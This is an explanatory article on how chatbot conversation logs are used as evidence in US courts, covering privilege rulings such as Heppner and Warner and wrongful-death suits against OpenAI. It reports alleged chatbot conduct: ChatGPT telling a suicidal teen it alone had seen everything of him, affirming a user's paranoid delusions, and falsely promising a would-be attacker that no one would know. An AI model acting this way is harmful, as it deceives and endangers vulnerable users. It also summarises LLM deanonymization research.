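Handing over logs in the copyright case is less of a risk to users' privacy than AOL's release of search data. AOL put its data on the open internet, whereas the publishers' lawyers and experts work under a protective order and have little reason to identify anyone. AOL also grouped each person's searches together. A random sample of single conversations usually reveals only part of what a person has told ChatGPT, although one long conversation can tell someone's whole life story.

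Research had shown the limits of scrubbing chatbot conversations before the case reached this point. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) analyzed real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models and sorted them by task and sensitive topic. It found identifying details in unexpected places, including 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. It also found that software for detecting such details is not enough, because it misses sensitive subjects such as sexual preferences and drug habits.

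Other work has tested whether language models can infer personal traits from people's writing. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues had models guess traits such as location, income and sex from Reddit posts, and the best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. A post can reveal these traits without stating them as a name or a number.

By 2026, models could identify people as well as infer their traits. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) used interviews about people's work that Anthropic had conducted with an AI interviewer and published. Using ordinary models with web search, Li linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to particular scientific works, and in some cases to one person. Scientists are easy to identify because they publish under their own names on narrow subjects. There is nothing online to match the nurse's story to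 unless she or a local newspaper has written about part of it.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues automated the process for larger groups in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). Their system uses a model to extract identifying clues from a person's posts, searches a second collection for people with similar clues, and then uses a model to compare the best candidates and reject weak matches. In their tests, which included matching accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, it found up to 68% of the correct matches while 90% of the matches it made were right. The best older method found almost none. The people in these tests had a second profile to find and had often written many posts, so the success rate for a single scrubbed chat would probably be much lower.

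Such a system needs outside information to compare the chats with, and the publishers' experts can't take irrelevant logs out of the secure environment. The access limits therefore protect the nurse better than the scrubbing does. If the files leaked, only the scrubbing would protect the nurse, and people could run newer models on the same text for years.

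## Users' own chats in court: R.K.C., Heppner and Warner

OpenAI removed names from the conversations it handed over in the New York Times case, and almost none of the people who wrote them had any part in the lawsuit. Someone who is suing, or facing a lawsuit or a criminal investigation, is more exposed because the other side knows whose chats it is reading and has a reason to look for the most damaging ones.

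### R.K.C.'s question about his father

In October 2024, a 14-year-old boy told ChatGPT that his father expected him to get a million-dollar settlement. He also asked about another of his father's remarks, writing, "If that doesn't make me happy what does. What does he mean." The exchange appears in court filings that call the boy R.K.C., according to the Washington Post investigation *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026).

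R.K.C. sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, claiming that their apps had addicted him. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Social Media’s Addictive Features on Trial* that the harms he claimed included anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with one's appearance). His suit was one of the Social Media Cases, which Judge Carolyn Kuhl is handling together in Los Angeles. It was due to be the second "bellwether", a test trial that helps both sides judge what the remaining cases are worth.

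The companies' lawyers obtained his chats in discovery, and some then became public. Waldvogel and De Vynck don't report what the defense argued based on the question about his father. Techdirt's *Some Parents Are Treating Suing Social Media As A Get Rich Quick Scheme*, an opinion piece, treats the question as evidence that the family sued for money and claims the chat ended the case.

That is a lot to conclude from one confused message. A family with a genuine claim would also talk about the settlement. Mike Morgan, a lawyer whose firm represented R.K.C., said the logs had "no bearing" on how the case was resolved, though he has an interest in saying so. Three of the companies had already settled when R.K.C. dropped his claims against Meta on July 22, 2026, days before jury selection. His lawyers cited the strain of a long trial. Meta also had evidence besides the logs. Daily Journal's *Florida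 minor drops Meta claims days before bellwether trial* (2026) reports that the company said he had averaged less than 10 minutes a day on Facebook and Instagram.

Companies in these cases have a strong reason to want intimate material, because if a plaintiff blames an app for his depression, the defense will look for other possible causes. Judge Kuhl has refused to exclude evidence of alternative causes, such as sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial*. A teenager's late-night questions to a chatbot about his family are an obvious place to look for such evidence.

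### How chats reach a courtroom

Waldvogel and De Vynck's count of 12 court cases citing chatbot logs in two years is probably much too low. The reporters relied on public records and local news, and neither the police nor the parties in a civil case have to present everything they collect. A chat that gives detectives a lead or prompts a settlement may never appear in a filing.

People often let police see their chats voluntarily. In September 2025, police in Springfield, Missouri, woke a student named Ryan Schaefer, whom they suspected of damaging 17 cars in a campus parking lot. He agreed to let them search his phone. At about 3:47 a.m. on the night of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if he had smashed several cars, and later, "Is there any way they could know it was me". He pleaded guilty and got five years of probation. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal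 Defense Lawyers told the Post that most people consent to such searches, though they have a right to refuse unless the police have a warrant.

Police can also use a warrant to search a suspect's home and devices, as the FBI did in Heppner's case, or to demand records from the chatbot company. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is a tiny share of its hundreds of millions of users, and the data can be account details rather than conversations. None of the cases that Waldvogel and De Vynck describe in detail involved a warrant to the company.

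In civil cases, chatbot records usually come from the user through discovery. *Private Thoughts, Public Evidence* (Giannoni, 2026), a law-firm guide, describes them as an emerging kind of discoverable evidence. In Michigan, a company sued a former tire salesman for soliciting its customers on behalf of a rival. After months of discovery, his lawyer volunteered a complete search of his devices to show openness. The search turned up a chat, written after the lawsuit began, in which the salesman asked whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted, even with a subpoena. In August 2026 the judge ordered him to pay some of the company's legal fees and called his conduct "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally withheld information.

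Chatbot companies sometimes report users to the authorities unprompted. OpenAI contacted the FBI about a Florida user, Darren Zhou, who had allegedly told ChatGPT repeatedly since March 2026 that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. The FBI alerted local police in May. They found that he had also been sending her anonymous texts, and said the chats made those threats more credible. Zhou pleaded guilty in August and got eight years of probation. Anthropic's standard differs slightly from OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk". According to the Daily Herald, Anthropic will disclose limited information if it believes in good faith that doing so is necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property.

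The Zhou case is a good argument for letting companies report users, since a woman may have been in real danger. But a person who types violent thoughts to get help controlling them could also be reported, if a reviewer mistakes the request for a threat.

### Why a user's own words count as evidence

A lawyer who obtains a chat can't automatically show it to a jury. The main obstacle for most out-of-court statements is the rule against hearsay, which generally bars using such a statement to prove that what it asserts is true, because the jury can't watch the speaker answer questions about it.

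Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801, which many states follow closely, a party's own statement isn't hearsay when the opposing side offers it. The usual justification is that people don't need a chance to cross-examine themselves. A jury could therefore have seen Schaefer's messages if he had stood trial.

The exemption applies only when a person's statements are offered against them. If an employee typed to a chatbot, "My manager grabbed me again today," her employer could use her chats against her, but she generally couldn't offer that message to prove that her manager grabbed her. She could sometimes use it for a narrower purpose, such as showing how frightened she was that evening or answering a claim that she invented the story later.

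R.K.C.'s message is more complicated because it repeats what his father said. To prove that a million dollars was coming, a lawyer would need a way around the hearsay rule for the father's words as well as the boy's. A lawyer who only wanted to show that the father was talking about money wouldn't need one for the father's words. The chatbot's replies are less of a problem because the rule covers statements made by people, and a jury often needs the replies to understand the user's messages.

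The lawyer must also authenticate the chat, meaning show that it is what the lawyer says it is. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to reach that conclusion. In Schaefer's case, an officer could have testified that the messages were on Schaefer's phone. Their time and subject also matched the damage. A sworn certificate from the chatbot company or a forensic examiner can often take the place of a witness. A screenshot is easier to challenge because anyone can edit one. If a family shares an account, it may be unclear who typed the message.

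A judge can still exclude a chat if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. This matters for intimate chats, which can embarrass a person without proving much. But the judge decides this after discovery, when the opposing lawyers have already read the chats.

Price, who works for defense lawyers, told the Post that with chatbot logs "there's no guessing at what your thought process is", meaning that prosecutors get the context along with the question. This seems too strong, because people exaggerate when they are upset, ask about things they would never do, and write fiction. Even with an exact record of what someone typed, a jury still has to guess how much of it they meant.

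### United States v. Heppner

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. He already had lawyers, but on his own initiative he used Claude to write reports outlining his possible defense. Prosecutors later charged him with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. When FBI agents searched his home, they seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

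Heppner's lawyers argued that the documents were privileged because he had typed in things he learned from his lawyers, meant to use the results to talk to them, and later shared the results with them. The government agreed not to read the documents until a judge decided.

Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against Heppner on February 10, 2026, and gave his reasons a week later. He believed no US court had faced the question before. Attorney-client privilege protects communications between a client and a lawyer that are confidential and made to get or give legal advice. Rakoff wrote in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) that the chats lacked at least two of these elements and perhaps all three.

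Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff wrote that this alone defeated the privilege claim. He also wrote that documents in an online word processor aren't automatically privileged, in response to some commentators who had compared using Claude to typing in one. He added, drawing on an article by the law professor Ira Robbins, that every recognized privilege requires "a trusting human relationship".

Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality, partly because he had shared his words with an outside company and partly because of Anthropic's privacy policy of February 19, 2025. He read the policy as notifying users that Anthropic collects their messages and Claude's replies, uses them to "train" Claude, and may disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities", even without a subpoena.

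Rakoff's description of training is too broad. Before the change it announced in August 2025, Anthropic trained on ordinary users' chats only in limited cases. Rakoff cited the older policy, but he didn't give the exact dates of Heppner's chats, so Heppner may have written some under the newer terms.

His point about disclosure was stronger, because the policy did let Anthropic share personal data in connection with disputes and litigation. But it's doubtful that such a clause should count for much. Email providers reserve similar rights, and clients email their lawyers every day without losing the privilege. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in stored emails even if the provider's terms allow it some access. That case concerned police searches, so it didn't bind Rakoff on privilege, but it shows that agreeing to a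 company's terms doesn't necessarily end all confidentiality. Anthropic also didn't disclose Heppner's chats; the FBI found them in his home.

**No direction from a lawyer.** Rakoff thought the purpose of the chats was a closer question. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, Claude might have counted as their agent, as an accountant helping a lawyer sometimes does. They conceded they had not. Rakoff therefore asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and noted that Claude tells users it can't provide formal legal advice.

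Sending the documents to his lawyers afterward didn't help, because sharing an unprivileged document with a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. Rakoff also held that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. This part of the ruling may affect the most people. A woman who pastes her divorce lawyer's email into a chatbot to find out what it means could lose the privilege for that email.

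Heppner's trial ended in May 2026 with convictions for securities fraud and wire fraud, among other charges.

### Work product: Warner and Tate Group

Heppner also claimed that the documents were work product, which is material prepared for a lawsuit and usually protected from the other side's demands. Rakoff rejected this because Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them, and the documents did not reveal the lawyers' strategy. He disagreed with an earlier ruling from his own district, *Shih v. Petal Card*, which had protected material that a party prepared without a lawyer's direction. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls this part of the decision surprising.

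On the same day that Rakoff ruled from the bench, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, Anthony Patti, reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself, had sued her former employer for discrimination. The defendants asked for "all documents and information concerning her use of third-party AI tools" in the case. Warner replied that she had used ChatGPT to help draft text, and that the defendants could not discover her thoughts.

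Patti refused the request. The federal rule on work product in civil cases covers material prepared "by or for another party or its representative", so Warner could claim the protection without a lawyer. The defendants argued that she had waived it by using ChatGPT. According to eDiscovery Today's *Preoccupation with Plaintiff's Use of AI* (2026), Patti called the request "a fishing expedition" and answered that waiver requires disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one, and that AI programs "are tools, not persons".

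Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* argues that the two decisions are consistent because the judges applied the same long-established principles to different facts. That is partly true. Sharing a privileged communication with an outsider can forfeit the privilege, but sharing work product with an outsider who isn't an adversary usually doesn't forfeit its protection. Unlike Heppner, Warner was also acting as her own lawyer.

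Rakoff and Patti still seem to disagree, though. Rakoff treated Claude as an outsider who had received Heppner's words, while Patti treated ChatGPT more like Microsoft Word. The Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law's *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* points out that the two companies' terms are similar, so the choice of chatbot can't explain the difference. It also notes that courts in Alabama and California had refused to extend work-product protection to people representing themselves, so other judges may not follow Patti even on that point.

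Later rulings have mostly protected chats:

- **Morgan v. V2X (March 2026).** A federal court agreed that sharing material with an AI tool doesn't waive work product.
- **Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive Capital (June 3, 2026).** Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court protected ChatGPT conversations that Kris Tate, an executive of the company that was suing, had prepared for the lawsuit.
- **Assini v. Hayward (June 4, 2026).** A New York trial judge quashed a subpoena for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account. According to the law firm Jones Walker, she held that using an AI tool does not surrender confidentiality, which directly contradicts Rakoff's view.

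The Texas ruling goes further than *Warner* because Tate was neither a lawyer nor representing himself. According to Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant’s AI Conversations*, the defendants had argued that the doctrine doesn't cover a non-lawyer's chats, or alternatively that sharing information with ChatGPT had waived it. Dorfman read the conversations privately before deciding, and he ordered the company to hand over some pages that weren't work product and to disclose any discovery material it had given ChatGPT. Lawyers disagree about what he made of *Heppner*. The law firm Foley & Lardner describes the ruling as expressly rejecting Rakoff's reasoning, but according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery*, Dorfman found the case irrelevant because a Texas rule governed the question.

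These decisions all come from trial courts, and none binds judges elsewhere. No appellate court appears to have settled the issue, and none in California had squarely done so when Advocate's *Defending client-AI communications in California discovery* appeared in 2026.

### Why chats used as therapy fall outside Jaffee

Work-product protection doesn't apply to a person who told ChatGPT about wanting to die, because that person wasn't preparing for a lawsuit. Patti's view of chatbots as tools doesn't help much either, because it makes a chat resemble a diary, and the other side in a civil lawsuit can generally demand a relevant diary.

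People in distress might expect the protection of the psychotherapist-patient privilege, which the US Supreme Court recognized for federal courts in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). In that case, a police officer shot and killed a man, then had extensive counseling with a licensed clinical social worker. The man's estate sued and asked for the counseling notes. The officer and the social worker refused to hand them over, and the trial judge told jurors they could presume that the notes were unfavorable to the officer. The estate won, but the appeals court ordered a new trial, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision.

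The Court's main reason was that therapy depends on candor. Patients who fear exposure will hold back, and treatment may then fail. The justices also thought that denying the privilege would produce little evidence, since patients would not say things they knew could reach a courtroom. Judge Simon, a federal judge in Oregon, later stated the resulting rule in *Swan v. Miss Beau Monde, Inc*. Federal courts can't force the disclosure of confidential communications between patients and licensed psychotherapists during diagnosis or treatment.

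A chatbot has no license, so this rule does not cover it, however much the conversation feels like therapy. A court that followed Rakoff would also find that the chat was not confidential and that there was no human relationship to protect. Laura Abelson, an evidence expert at Southern Methodist University, told the Post that courts are very unlikely to find such chats privileged without new rules.

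The strongest argument for extending *Jaffee* is that its reasoning about candor seems to fit people who confide in chatbots. The best reply is that people already confide in chatbots without any privilege, so the evidence exists and courts benefit from access to it. Experiments could test how much people hold back. Federal judges have some room to act because Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets them develop privileges "in the light of reason and experience". But all 50 states had some form of therapist privilege before *Jaffee*, and nothing comparable exists for chatbots. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is among those who want a new privilege for chatbot conversations.

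A court might treat chats differently if a licensed therapist asked the patient to write them between sessions. Rakoff remarked that Claude could have acted as a lawyer's agent, and a patient could argue that a chatbot can similarly act as a therapist's agent. The argument would be strongest if the therapist had chosen a service that promised confidentiality.

### How a lawsuit can open a therapist's notes

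Even a patient's privilege with a real therapist can be lost when the patient sues. Federal courts disagree on whether people waive it simply by asking for money for emotional distress, and Simon found that they use three tests to decide.

Under the *broad* test, asking for emotional distress damages is enough to give the other side access to a person's mental health records. The argument is that it would be unfair to let someone demand payment for psychological harm while hiding records that could show its cause. In *Doe v. Oberweis Dairy* (2006), a high school student who worked part-time for the company sued over sexual harassment by a supervisor, who went to prison for having sex with her. The appeals court let the company see her psychiatric records. It reasoned that the company could have demanded a psychiatric examination anyway, and that the judge could seal the records.

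Under the *middle* test, a plaintiff waives the privilege by claiming a specific psychiatric disorder or unusually severe distress, but not by claiming only "garden variety" distress, the ordinary upset anyone might feel after being mistreated.

Under the *narrow* test, patients keep the privilege unless they try to use the therapy as evidence, for example by calling the therapist as an expert witness. Simon adopted this test. The Supreme Court had refused to let judges weigh privacy against the need for evidence case by case, saying that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all". The defense can still challenge a claim of distress by questioning the plaintiff about other sources of stress, interviewing witnesses, and finding out when the plaintiff saw a therapist, since the dates aren't privileged.

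The narrow test seems closest to *Jaffee*, because a patient can't speak freely in therapy if a later lawsuit might expose everything. But the broad test has appellate support. Simon says that the Seventh and Eighth Circuits appear to follow the narrow approach, but in the decisions he quotes, including *Oberweis*, the courts held that the plaintiffs had to give up their records.

State law can differ. In Massachusetts, a judge may order disclosure if the plaintiff has put their mental condition in issue and justice requires it. *Jaffee* ruled out this kind of balancing in federal court. Gordon (2026) ordered disclosure in *Alexandra Flessas v. Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority*, where the plaintiff said a vehicle accident had left her with a brain injury. An expert for the transit authority said that psychiatric and neurological symptoms overlap. Gordon limited the records to the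 period starting three years before the accident, allowed only the defense's lawyers and experts to see them, and kept them out of the public file.

Because R.K.C. was suing over anxiety and depression, he might have had to disclose a therapist's notes too. But those notes usually summarize a session, while a chat log contains every word.

### An employee who confided in a therapist and a chatbot

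Suppose Maria, a bookkeeper, sues her employer in federal court for sexual harassment by her manager and asks for emotional distress damages. She saw a therapist six times. She also wrote to ChatGPT most nights for a year, about the manager but also about her mother's death and her husband's drinking. After hiring a lawyer, she asked the chatbot how strong her case was.

The employer asks for the therapist's notes and for "all communications with any artificial intelligence platform related to your claims", wording that *Advocate* expects defense lawyers to use. Whether the employer gets each record depends on the test the judge applies and the kind of record.

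| Record | Broad test | Middle test | Narrow test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's notes | Employer gets them | Employer gets them if Maria claims a disorder or severe distress | Maria keeps them private unless she relies on the therapy |
| Chats about her distress | No privilege | No privilege | No privilege |

The judge only has to decide whether the chats are relevant and whether the request for them is proportionate. The messages about the manager clearly meet both tests. Those about her mother and husband probably do too, because the employer will argue that grief and a bad marriage caused her insomnia.

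Maria's lawyer can still narrow the request. The New York decision in *Assini* is a useful precedent against demands for a whole account, and Gordon's limits on dates and access would work just as well for chats. The lawyer could also ask the judge to read disputed chats privately first, as Dorfman did in Texas. Gordon refused to do this with therapy records because he thought a judge without expert help might miss their medical significance.

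Her questions about the strength of her case are more likely to be protected. She wrote them because of the lawsuit, so *Tate Group* and probably *Warner* would support a work-product claim. A judge who agreed with Rakoff would ask whether her lawyer had told her to use the chatbot. If she had pasted in documents that her employer gave her in discovery, she might have to reveal which ones.

Maria could also give up her claim for emotional distress. In *In re Sims* (2008), a prisoner who said guards had beaten him withdrew all but the most ordinary claims of pain and suffering, and an appeals court let him keep his psychiatric records private. Withdrawing Maria's claim would protect her therapist's notes under any of the tests and make many of the chats irrelevant, but she would lose compensation for the harm that sent her to a therapist.

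Deleting the chats would be Maria's worst option. Once she expects to sue, she has a duty to preserve relevant evidence, and the Michigan salesman's case shows how a judge may treat someone who appears to be hiding it. If the chats still exist at trial, the employer's lawyer can read out what she wrote about her husband, but she generally can't use what she wrote about her manager to prove what he did.

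## Suits against OpenAI over deaths: Raine, Adams and Tumbler Ridge

When a family sues OpenAI over a death it blames on ChatGPT, both sides need the chat log, and OpenAI usually has the fullest copy. The person who wrote the messages is dead and can't object to their use, and OpenAI has to defend itself with private conversations that it says it wants to protect.

### Adam Raine's chats

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn. After his death, his father searched his phone for an explanation, expecting to find it in text messages or social media, and instead found the conversations with ChatGPT. The family printed more than 3,000 pages of them. They didn't need OpenAI's help because Adam's history was still in his account. If he had deleted his chats, they would probably have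 found very little.

Adam Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. They quoted a reply in which ChatGPT told Adam that his brother knew only the side of him that he chose to show, while it had seen everything. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign for his family to find, ChatGPT urged him not to. By his parents' count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

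OpenAI responded on November 25, 2025, that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death. It also argued that he had broken its terms, which require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid bypassing the safeguards.

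These counts don't contradict each other, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still say something terrible in between. The important evidence is what it said on the worst nights and in what order, which neither total shows.

OpenAI said in a statement that the parents had quoted Adam's chats selectively, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal and limited what it cited in public. This was better for Adam's privacy than putting thousands of pages on the public docket, but the parts OpenAI did make public were also intimate. It told the court that in his chats he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used ChatGPT and had blamed a medication for making his depression worse.

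Adam's parents had made his state of mind the subject of the lawsuit, so OpenAI was entitled to respond. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the company's lawyers had also asked the family for a list of the people at his memorial service, along with photographs, videos and eulogies.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg's missing chats

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, in their Connecticut home, and then killed himself. Adams was 83 and had never used ChatGPT. In December her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced Soelberg's delusions and taught him to see his mother as an enemy (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*).

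The publicly available chats come from several hours of video that Soelberg posted on YouTube, in which he scrolled through his conversations. The videos show ChatGPT telling him that he wasn't mentally ill and agreeing that people were conspiring against him, but they don't show any specific conversation about killing his mother or himself. If he had one, OpenAI would have the record, and the estate says the company declined to provide the full history.

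OpenAI's public statement on the suit did not address this refusal, so its reason is unclear. The refusal looks bad beside OpenAI's position in the Raine case, where it argued in November that only a full reading of a dead user's chats would be fair. By December it was refusing to show another dead user's full chats to that user's family. The same lawyer, Jay Edelson, represents both families. The charge of selective disclosure is that OpenAI produces the whole log when it helps the defense and cites privacy when it might not.

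OpenAI's refusal to hand over chats before a lawsuit seems defensible. The Raines already had their son's chats and had quoted them in court, but Adams's estate was asking for the chats of another adult, the man who had killed her. Users would be much worse off if companies handed over private conversations to anyone with a sympathetic claim. Once there is a lawsuit, a judge can order disclosure and limit who sees the logs. However, a family may have to sue before it can find out whether it has a case.

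Soelberg's estate, whose interests differ from those of his mother's estate, is also suing over his conversations about her. It filed a separate federal suit on December 29, 2025, which Law360 lists as *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). In March OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit because it largely mirrored the one from the mother's estate, according to Law360. On April 13, 2026, the judge let it continue, finding "substantial doubt" that the mother's case would resolve it.

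### Who controls a dead user's chats

OpenAI's terms give users ownership of what they type and of ChatGPT's replies, which suggests the chats should pass to a user's heirs, as letters would. But ownership doesn't help the heirs if only OpenAI can give them access. When Adams's estate sued, Ars Technica could find no OpenAI policy on what happens to chats after a user dies.

Without such a policy, the ordinary rules apply. Chats stay until the user deletes them, so they normally remain after the user dies. OpenAI's terms let it close free accounts that have been inactive for more than a year, but don't require it to. By contrast, Google and Apple let people choose someone to receive data from their account after death. Facebook lets them name a "legacy contact", who can manage the profile but can't read private messages.

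Most US states have a law on executors' access to digital property, based on a model law called the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. By default, an executor can get a list showing who exchanged electronic communications with the dead person and when, but can get the contents only if the person agreed to it, for example in a will or through a company's own tool. Other digital files are easier to obtain. It is unclear whether a ChatGPT conversation counts as a communication or a file, and the model law takes its definition of a communication from the Stored Communications Act, whose application to chatbots is disputed.

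Courts have also had to decide whether an executor can consent to disclosure on a dead person's behalf. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017), a dead man's family wanted his emails, and the highest court in Massachusetts held that his personal representatives could consent to their disclosure. It did not hold that Yahoo had to hand them over.

European law provides little help. The GDPR's preamble excludes the dead from its protection and leaves the matter to individual countries.

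The Raines learned what had happened to their son from his chat log, but giving parents automatic access could be wrong in other cases. If a 19-year-old woman dies without a will after telling a chatbot for months about what her father did to her, her father may well end up controlling her estate. A setting that asked users in advance who, if anyone, should see their chats would handle both cases better than a single rule, although most people would never open it.

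### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The victims were her mother, her brother, five students and an education assistant. She then killed herself.

In June 2025, OpenAI flagged and banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Employees discussed whether to tell the police, and the company decided not to. She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. After the attack, Altman wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police.

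Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and victims' families sued OpenAI in California. By September 2026 there were 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*, and the government of British Columbia sued the same month. OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.

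The main factual dispute is why nobody called the police. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account to the Canadian police. The company replies that its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Some of the suits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked the referral to protect the company's image, which OpenAI denies (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

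### Judge Corley's ruling, argument by argument

The plaintiffs' complaints and briefs quoted Van Rootselaar's chats, and OpenAI asked the court to keep those parts sealed. District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3, 2026, allowing only narrow redactions.

US court records are public unless someone shows a good reason to close them. For documents closely related to the merits of a case, federal courts in California require "compelling" reasons, supported by specific facts, that outweigh the public's interest in access. OpenAI therefore had to justify secrecy, and Corley found that it had not done so, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the messages.

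OpenAI cited the continuing investigation by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police as a reason for sealing. Corley answered that the police had not asked for sealing. This seems right, since they are best placed to know what would damage their inquiry.

Corley dismissed OpenAI's reference to British Columbia's privacy law as "vague". The province itself opposed sealing. She also noted that in more than a month, no entity or individual in British Columbia had "asserted any privacy interest", though the person with the most obvious interest, the user herself, was dead. The province's privacy commissioner also wants the logs, along with OpenAI's records of its decision not to report the user, according to the Canadian lawyer Lee (2026) in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*.

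The part of the ruling on the Stored Communications Act matters most for other users. OpenAI argued that the Act restricted disclosure, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, or that the company could not consent to the disclosure itself.

Corley accepted the plaintiffs' requests to redact practical guidance on making weapons and references to third parties, whom the plaintiffs described as living people. She found one such name in the complaint from the British Columbia entities. She rejected their request to redact "potential minor sexual content", writing that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

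Her reasoning on that last point is hard to fault, because the public can't judge the claim without seeing the replies. But it means that some of the most private things a troubled teenager ever typed are public because of what she later did, while the living people she mentioned are protected.

Complaints were unsealed on December 8, and Johnson (2026) quotes from them in *‘Barbie with a body count’*. They do not contain the complete logs, which the British Columbia entities had attached as an exhibit. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the parties had seven days to discuss that exhibit and 14 days to file a further sealing motion. CP24 describes the withheld part more narrowly, as the chats about weapons and explosives.

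In one of the released exchanges, Van Rootselaar raised the possibility of an attack and asked what would stop her. ChatGPT allegedly replied that it would not call the police, and later, "You could tell me anything and no one would know." If the quotation is accurate, the chatbot falsely promised secrecy, contradicting OpenAI's own policies. OpenAI stored the messages, its staff could read them, and some have since appeared in the press.

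#### Selective quoting, again

A less redacted version of OpenAI's motion to dismiss became public on December 7, weeks after OpenAI filed the motion, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. In the motion, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also says that after ChatGPT gave several safer replies in autumn 2025, she complained about the new version, said she would use another AI, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%.

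As in the Raine case, a large number of refusals doesn't show what happened when the software didn't refuse. It could even help the plaintiffs, because 1,800 refusals gave the company many chances to notice the user. OpenAI's complaint about context is fair in principle, but the company made it while asking the court to keep that context secret.

### Does the Stored Communications Act cover a chatbot?

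Congress wrote the Act for two kinds of business. An "electronic communication service", such as an email provider, lets people send and receive messages. A "remote computing service" offers the public computer storage or processing, which in the 1980s meant companies that rented out time on large computers. The Act doesn't protect data held by a service that fits neither category, however private the data is.

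Although ChatGPT looks like a messaging app, its users normally write to OpenAI's own system rather than to another person. In *Crowley v. CyberSource* (2001), a federal court in California held that Amazon did not become a communication service just because customers sent it information through its website. OpenAI could be in the same position. ChatGPT's group chats, in which several people write to one another, are closer to a communication service.

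Even if ChatGPT is a communication service, the Act allows disclosure with the consent of the sender or the intended recipient. If OpenAI is the intended recipient of users' messages, it could consent to disclosing them. Corley seems to have had this in mind when she noted that OpenAI had not shown it was unable to consent.

The second category seems to fit better, because ChatGPT processes text that the user sends. But the ban on disclosure by these services covers only material that the company holds "solely" to provide storage or processing to the customer, and only if the company isn't authorized to access the contents for other purposes. Training models is another purpose, and users who leave the training setting on have authorized it.

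A California appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2024. It held that the Act did not prevent Snap and Meta from disclosing users' messages because the companies' terms let them use the contents for their own business. The state's Supreme Court then agreed to review the decision.

If courts applied this reasoning to chatbots, a user's legal protection could depend partly on whether they let OpenAI train on their chats. Someone who opted out might have a claim to the Act's protection that someone who tapped "Accept" would not. Business customers would have a stronger claim, because OpenAI doesn't train on their chats by default. But even people who opt out might not qualify, because OpenAI also reviews chats for safety.

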